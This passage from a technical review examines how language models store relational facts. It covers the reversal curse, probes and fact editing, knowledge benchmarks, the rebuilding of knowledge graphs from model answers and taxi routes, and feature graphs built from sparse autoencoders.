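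Some training facts appeared in both orders and the test facts in only one. The last column shows what happened when training never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for:

| Facts | Gap-filling | Left to right with hidden copy | That entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86% | 45% | 0% |

So neither method taught the models a general ability to reverse facts. The models could answer the reverse question only if training had made them predict the entity that answers it.

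Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the vectors inside the models' multi-layer perceptrons at the point where the answer belongs, and found that the vector for a fact was far from the vector for its reverse. But the two prompts have different answers, so their vectors would probably differ there even if the model stored both directions together.

Two distant vectors could still have a regular connection. If reversing a fact always moved its vector by a similar step, the differences between facts and their reverses would have something in common. The researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish

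$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = h(\text{fact}) - h(\text{its reverse})$$

from the difference between the fact and some other stored fact. They used three controls, in which the other fact had the same source entity, the same relation, or nothing in common with the first.

In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't tell a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact or to one with the same relation. In the gap-filling model, the probe mainly confused reversals with jumps to other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models seem to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. We would expect this under the storage scheme that Ravfogel and colleagues propose, where Ada's vector has a block for her child and Ben's vector needs its own block for his mother.

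They caution that a linear probe can't rule out a nonlinear connection. It can also miss some linear ones. Suppose a fact's vector is (1, 3) and reversing the fact swaps the entries, giving (3, 1). The difference is (−2, 2). For another fact, (4, 2), the reverse is (2, 4) and the difference is (2, −2). Swapping is a linear operation, but the two differences average to zero. A logistic probe needs a difference in the averages to learn anything, so it would find nothing here. Kim and colleagues' results show that this is a practical concern, since their translational probe, which also relied on differences, missed most of the structure that the bilinear probe found.

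### When one direction changes

A program could store (Ada, parent of, Ben) and (Ben, child of, Ada) as unrelated rows and still pass a test on both. Each row has the right direction, so the program wouldn't mistake Ben for Ada's parent. But it would have no record that the two rows state the same fact, so changing only one of them would cause errors.

Kim and colleagues tested this by editing facts. They retrained part of one layer on a new fact, in which a woman had a different husband from the same family. They then checked whether the model's output also changed to name her as the new husband's wife and him as the father of her children.

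The edit itself almost always worked. In the model that had avoided the reversal curse, the related answers usually changed too. In the other model, they almost never changed, although it had answered questions about both husbands and wives perfectly before the edit. Its correct answers must have come from entries that it could not update together.

Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear probe accounted for 94% of the variance in how well edits spread. This correlation doesn't prove that the bilinear structure causes edits to spread, because the researchers didn't alter the structure to see whether the spreading would stop.

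Diffusion models can fail the same test. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited facts in two of these models, LLaDA and Dream. They found that the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the hidden state of the entity named in the question. The next layers use that state to look up the fact, so a question about Ada and one about Ben start the lookup from different states.

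| Edit | Reverse questions right, LLaDA | Reverse questions right, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| Forward only | 23% | 20% |
| Both directions, one wording each | 42% | 73% |
| Both directions, several partly hidden wordings | 63% | 84% |

The forward edit succeeded about 95% of the time in both models but had almost no effect on their answers to the reverse questions. Guo and colleagues had to add the reverse fact separately, with its own value, so anyone who edits the fact again must change both directions.

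## What graph appears when a model's answers are put together?

You can rebuild a language model's graph without access to its hidden states by asking it many questions and putting the answers together. The graph depends on which facts the model stores and on how it retrieves and uses them, so a wrong link doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact.

### From missing words to sets of questions

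*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced LAMA, an influential test of this kind. LAMA turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Cleo lives in ___", and checks how highly the model ranks the right word within a fixed vocabulary. This is much like link prediction, with the language model in place of a score function.

A prompt's wording affects the result. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", which models may complete less accurately than "Obama worked as a ___". *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) treats a LAMA score as only a lower bound, because varied prompts raised BERT's scores considerably. Some gaps also have several right answers. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that "Birds have ___" could end in "legs" or "eyes", but the ranking tends to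 ignore this.

A LAMA score can also overstate what a model knows, because a model that never learned where anyone was born can guess "London" every time and sometimes be right.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) describes later tests that checked whether answers change with negation, distracting words or small differences in the prompt. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) compares whole statements instead of single words. The model has to give "Cleo lives in Oslo" a higher probability than the same sentence with other cities. This works for models that fill gaps and for models that process text from left to right.

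Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, address both wording and guessing. They chose 2,150 facts from Wikipedia whose answers are hard to guess, and wrote ten questions about each:

- Two questions include the original text up to the answer. A fact counts as encoded if most of the model's eight responses to either question are right.
- Four questions leave out that text and ask for the fact in both directions, with two wordings each. A fact counts as known only if most responses to all four are right.
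- Four multiple-choice questions each offer three plausible wrong answers.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without written-out reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it.

The different pass marks explain some of this gap. If a model got each question right for 90% of the facts, and its errors were independent, it would answer at least one of the two encoding questions correctly for 99% of facts, but all four recall questions for only 66%. Errors about the same fact are probably related, so the real effect should be smaller. Other evidence for the gap doesn't depend on the pass marks. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder with multiple choice.

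A right answer doesn't prove that the fact was in the model's training data. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that studies of model knowledge rarely check what the model was trained on. Calderon and colleagues rely on the likelihood that Wikipedia was in the training data.

### Asking about one entity after another

GPTKB starts with one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for triples about him. It then asks about new entities that appear as objects in those triples, and so on, so it doesn't need a list of questions. The first run, with GPT-4o-mini, produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities for $3,500, according to *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025). For *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on a graph of similar size from GPT-4.1.

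Using names to identify entities merges the city of Munich with the film *Munich*. It also splits New York City and the Big Apple into two entities. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) therefore gives every entity an identifier and a short description. When a triple mentions "Munich", its program uses text embeddings to find the five entities with the most similar names. A language model then selects the matching entity, if there is one. For example, it can infer from (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich) that this Munich is a film.

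The result, GPTKB 2.0, has 38.4 million triples from GPT-5.1, with about 1.6 million entities and 207,633 relation types. It took 70 days and cost $6,992. Hu and colleagues checked samples by hand for wrong merges and wrong splits:

| | Merges that were right | Splits that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Entities with the same name | 98% | 100% |
| Entities with different names | 91% | 95% |
| Relation types | 89% | 91% |
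| Entity types | 87% | 94% |

The merging changes the graph greatly. A version that used names as identifiers listed 365 entities as Eurozone members. GPTKB 2.0 lists 30, and the real number is 21. Hu and colleagues attribute the excess to the difficulty of separating countries from their governments.

Some relation types contain part of the fact in their names. In (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75 km), for example, Dresden is in the relation's name instead of being an entity, so a program that follows links from Chemnitz would not reach Dresden through this triple.

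In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), people judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples true and 2% false. An automated judge with web search rated 92.8% of 1,000 triples true and 0.5% false. Across the whole graph, 2% would be about 770,000 false triples and 0.5% about 190,000. When the automated judge ran without the subjects' descriptions, the share it rated true fell to 80%, so many triples are hard to verify unless you know which entity the name stands for.

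These checks only partly cover direction. The judges would mark a reversed fact such as (Ben, parent of, Ada) as false, so few triples can have the wrong direction. But they looked at each triple separately, so they couldn't tell whether the entries for two linked entities agree. If the model names Ben as Ada's child but someone else as Ben's mother, a random sample of 200 would almost never include both triples. Such conflicts are plausible because models often fail on reverse questions.

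Many entities may have no entry of their own. Hu and colleagues give an average of 38.4 triples per entity, which matches the total number of triples only if about one million entities appear as subjects. The other 600,000 or so would then appear only as objects.

Similarly, the figures for entity types measure only whether the program was right to merge types such as "film" and "movie". A wrong type for a particular entity would appear only among the false triples. Neither kind of check measures how many of the facts stored in GPT-5.1 are missing from the graph.

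### A street map rebuilt from taxi routes

For a street map, the complete and correct graph is available. Each street is a triple such as (first intersection, north-west, second intersection), with compass directions as the relation types. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some transformers on shortest paths and others on random walks, with each route written as a start, a destination and a list of directions.

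The models almost always chose a legal next turn, but this is a weak test. Suppose players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two measures based on longer continuations. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

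- **Compression** uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both, and any difference is an error.
- **Distinction** uses two routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are legal after the first route but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's output that are real.

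In a knowledge graph, poor compression would correspond to splitting one entity into two, and poor distinction to merging two entities into one. The program that drops discs at random has a recall of zero because it treats all boards the same.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
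| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could usually recover the taxi's location from the hidden states, but even the best model treated two routes to the same place differently about half the time.

Vafa and colleagues sampled this model's routes between 6,400 pairs of places to draw the map they implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a new street only when a route couldn't be drawn with real streets. The rebuilt map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone doesn't explain the strange streets.

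Detours also caused problems. The model trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 69% of the time when random legal turns replaced 1% of its choices. The model trained on random walks was much less affected, and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random turns replaced 75% of its choices.

### A missing map or a lost driver?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They averaged the hidden states for each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's location. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

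The vectors also encoded the streets. In 99.4% of cases, the vector for an intersection showed exactly which turns are legal there. A linear map for each compass direction, much like a linear relational embedding, then gave the correct next intersection for 89% of legal turns. Together these results recover most of a typed, directed graph, including which links don't exist.

Beckmann and colleagues also showed that the model uses the location. They changed the hidden state so that it encoded a different intersection next to the destination, where the taxi would need a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

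They trace the illegal turns to the model losing track of its position. Most of the variation among more than 4,500 intersection vectors lies in only 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. When a taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the signal for its true location weakens. The vector for another intersection can then dominate, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true location.

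Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the correct location vector after every turn:

| Test | Original model | With the location strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Routes without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This supports their account, but many failures remain on the last two tests. They also had to know the true location at every step, both to find the vectors and to make the correction. Someone building a map from only the model's routes would still get the impossible streets.

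The defence doesn't apply to the models trained on shortest paths. In the shortest-path model without varied traffic, only 13% of intersections reached 90% accuracy. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 91% in Vafa and colleagues' table, which is an average over positions, whereas the 13% is the share of intersections that reached a cutoff.

### Using the same knowledge for a new task

A model might store the right structure but use it only for its original task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training a model further on small datasets for new tasks. In each dataset, the right output depends only on the true state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. If the model has learned to rely on these states, it should generalise in the same way for two inputs with the same state, and usually differently for inputs with different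 states.

They first trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its output. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. On one sample of solar systems, the best formula was instead

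$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$$

and on four other samples it was different again. A model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to output the full board in the game Othello, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Models also generalised more similarly between different boards when those boards had the same legal moves. They appear to have kept what they needed to predict the next move and merged some boards that differed in other ways. A transformer trained on Othello distinguished boards less well on the new tasks than an untrained one (0.62 compared with 0.84).

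Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, but each intersection could still be told apart. For 91% of intersections, the vector was closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. The researchers argue that this grouping is useful because confusing two such intersections doesn't lead to an illegal turn. However, they didn't train the taxi model on new tasks, so their reply doesn't address the results on orbits and Othello.

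### Answers that a model never gives

A probe can also reveal facts that are missing from a model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues, who found that a probe ranked answers better than the model's own probabilities did, sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in the sample, but the probe scored it above every wrong answer once the researchers added it.

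One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same code. For Gemma 2, the answers got these scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
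| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

There are eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in three pairs when scored by the model's probability of writing it, in five when scored by the model's probability of calling it true, and in all eight when scored by the probe. But the probe scored every answer below 0.5, so it would have rejected them all in a yes-or-no test.

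Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. They tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Its answer was always "yes", which was wrong half the time. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. Moving the cutoff between the two answers, without changing the model, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the probe was ahead by less than 0.01.

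A badly placed cutoff can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, though, because they compare the scores of different answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. The tasks also differ, since judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't require recalling a fact.

Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features such as length and format predicted which ones were right at least as well as a probe did. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues added came from a dataset, so a probe might score them higher partly because of their form. Short names can differ less in form than whole sentences can, but a baseline that uses only the text of each answer would help show whether form affects the probe's scores.

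The practical gain has been small so far. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the samples had always included the right answer.

### Whose relations are in a graph of features?

Researchers can also build a graph from a model's internal features instead of its answers. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model and used sparse autoencoders to split the model's hidden states into features. They kept the features specific to biology, using history and geology textbooks for comparison.

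They linked these features in two graphs. The first links features that tend to be active in the same sentences. If one feature is active in 10 sentences, another in 20, and both in 5, the strength of the link is 5 / (10 + 20 − 5) = 0.2. The second graph has directed links from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a network that approximates the step from one layer to the next with a small number of active units. A link is strong if both features are active and an active unit connects them.

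A language model then reads sentences from the textbook and writes a short phrase for each link. The parts of the graph therefore have different origins:

| Part of the graph | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Strength of a link | Activity in the Gemma model, seen through the autoencoders and transcoder |
| Direction of a link | The order of the two layers |
| Name of a feature | A text description of the feature |
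| Relation type | The labelling model, based mainly on textbook sentences |

The direction of a link shows which feature supports the other in the next layer, unlike in a knowledge graph. A link from "parent" to "child" would mean that the "parent" feature supports the "child" feature, not that one person is another's parent.

The relation types are even less certain to come from the Gemma model. In one case, a feature described as "yellow" was linked to "national parks". The sentences behind the link were about Yellowstone, so the labelling model could recognise a place name instead of a colour. This probably gives a better label, but the information came from the text. The labelling model could also add information about Yellowstone from its own training.

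Winnicki and colleagues instruct it to rely on the sentences and reject vague phrases, which limits such additions. However, their numerical tests measure how well the first graph follows the book's chapters, not whether the labels are right. At the sentence level, 87% of the total link strength was between features from the same chapter. Part of this agreement comes from the filter, which favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book.

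A control could show how much Gemma contributes to the labels. The labelling model would receive the same feature descriptions, but with sentences chosen by keyword search instead of by Gemma's activity. If the labelling model still wrote the same relation types, they would be evidence about the textbook and the labelling model, not about what Gemma represents.
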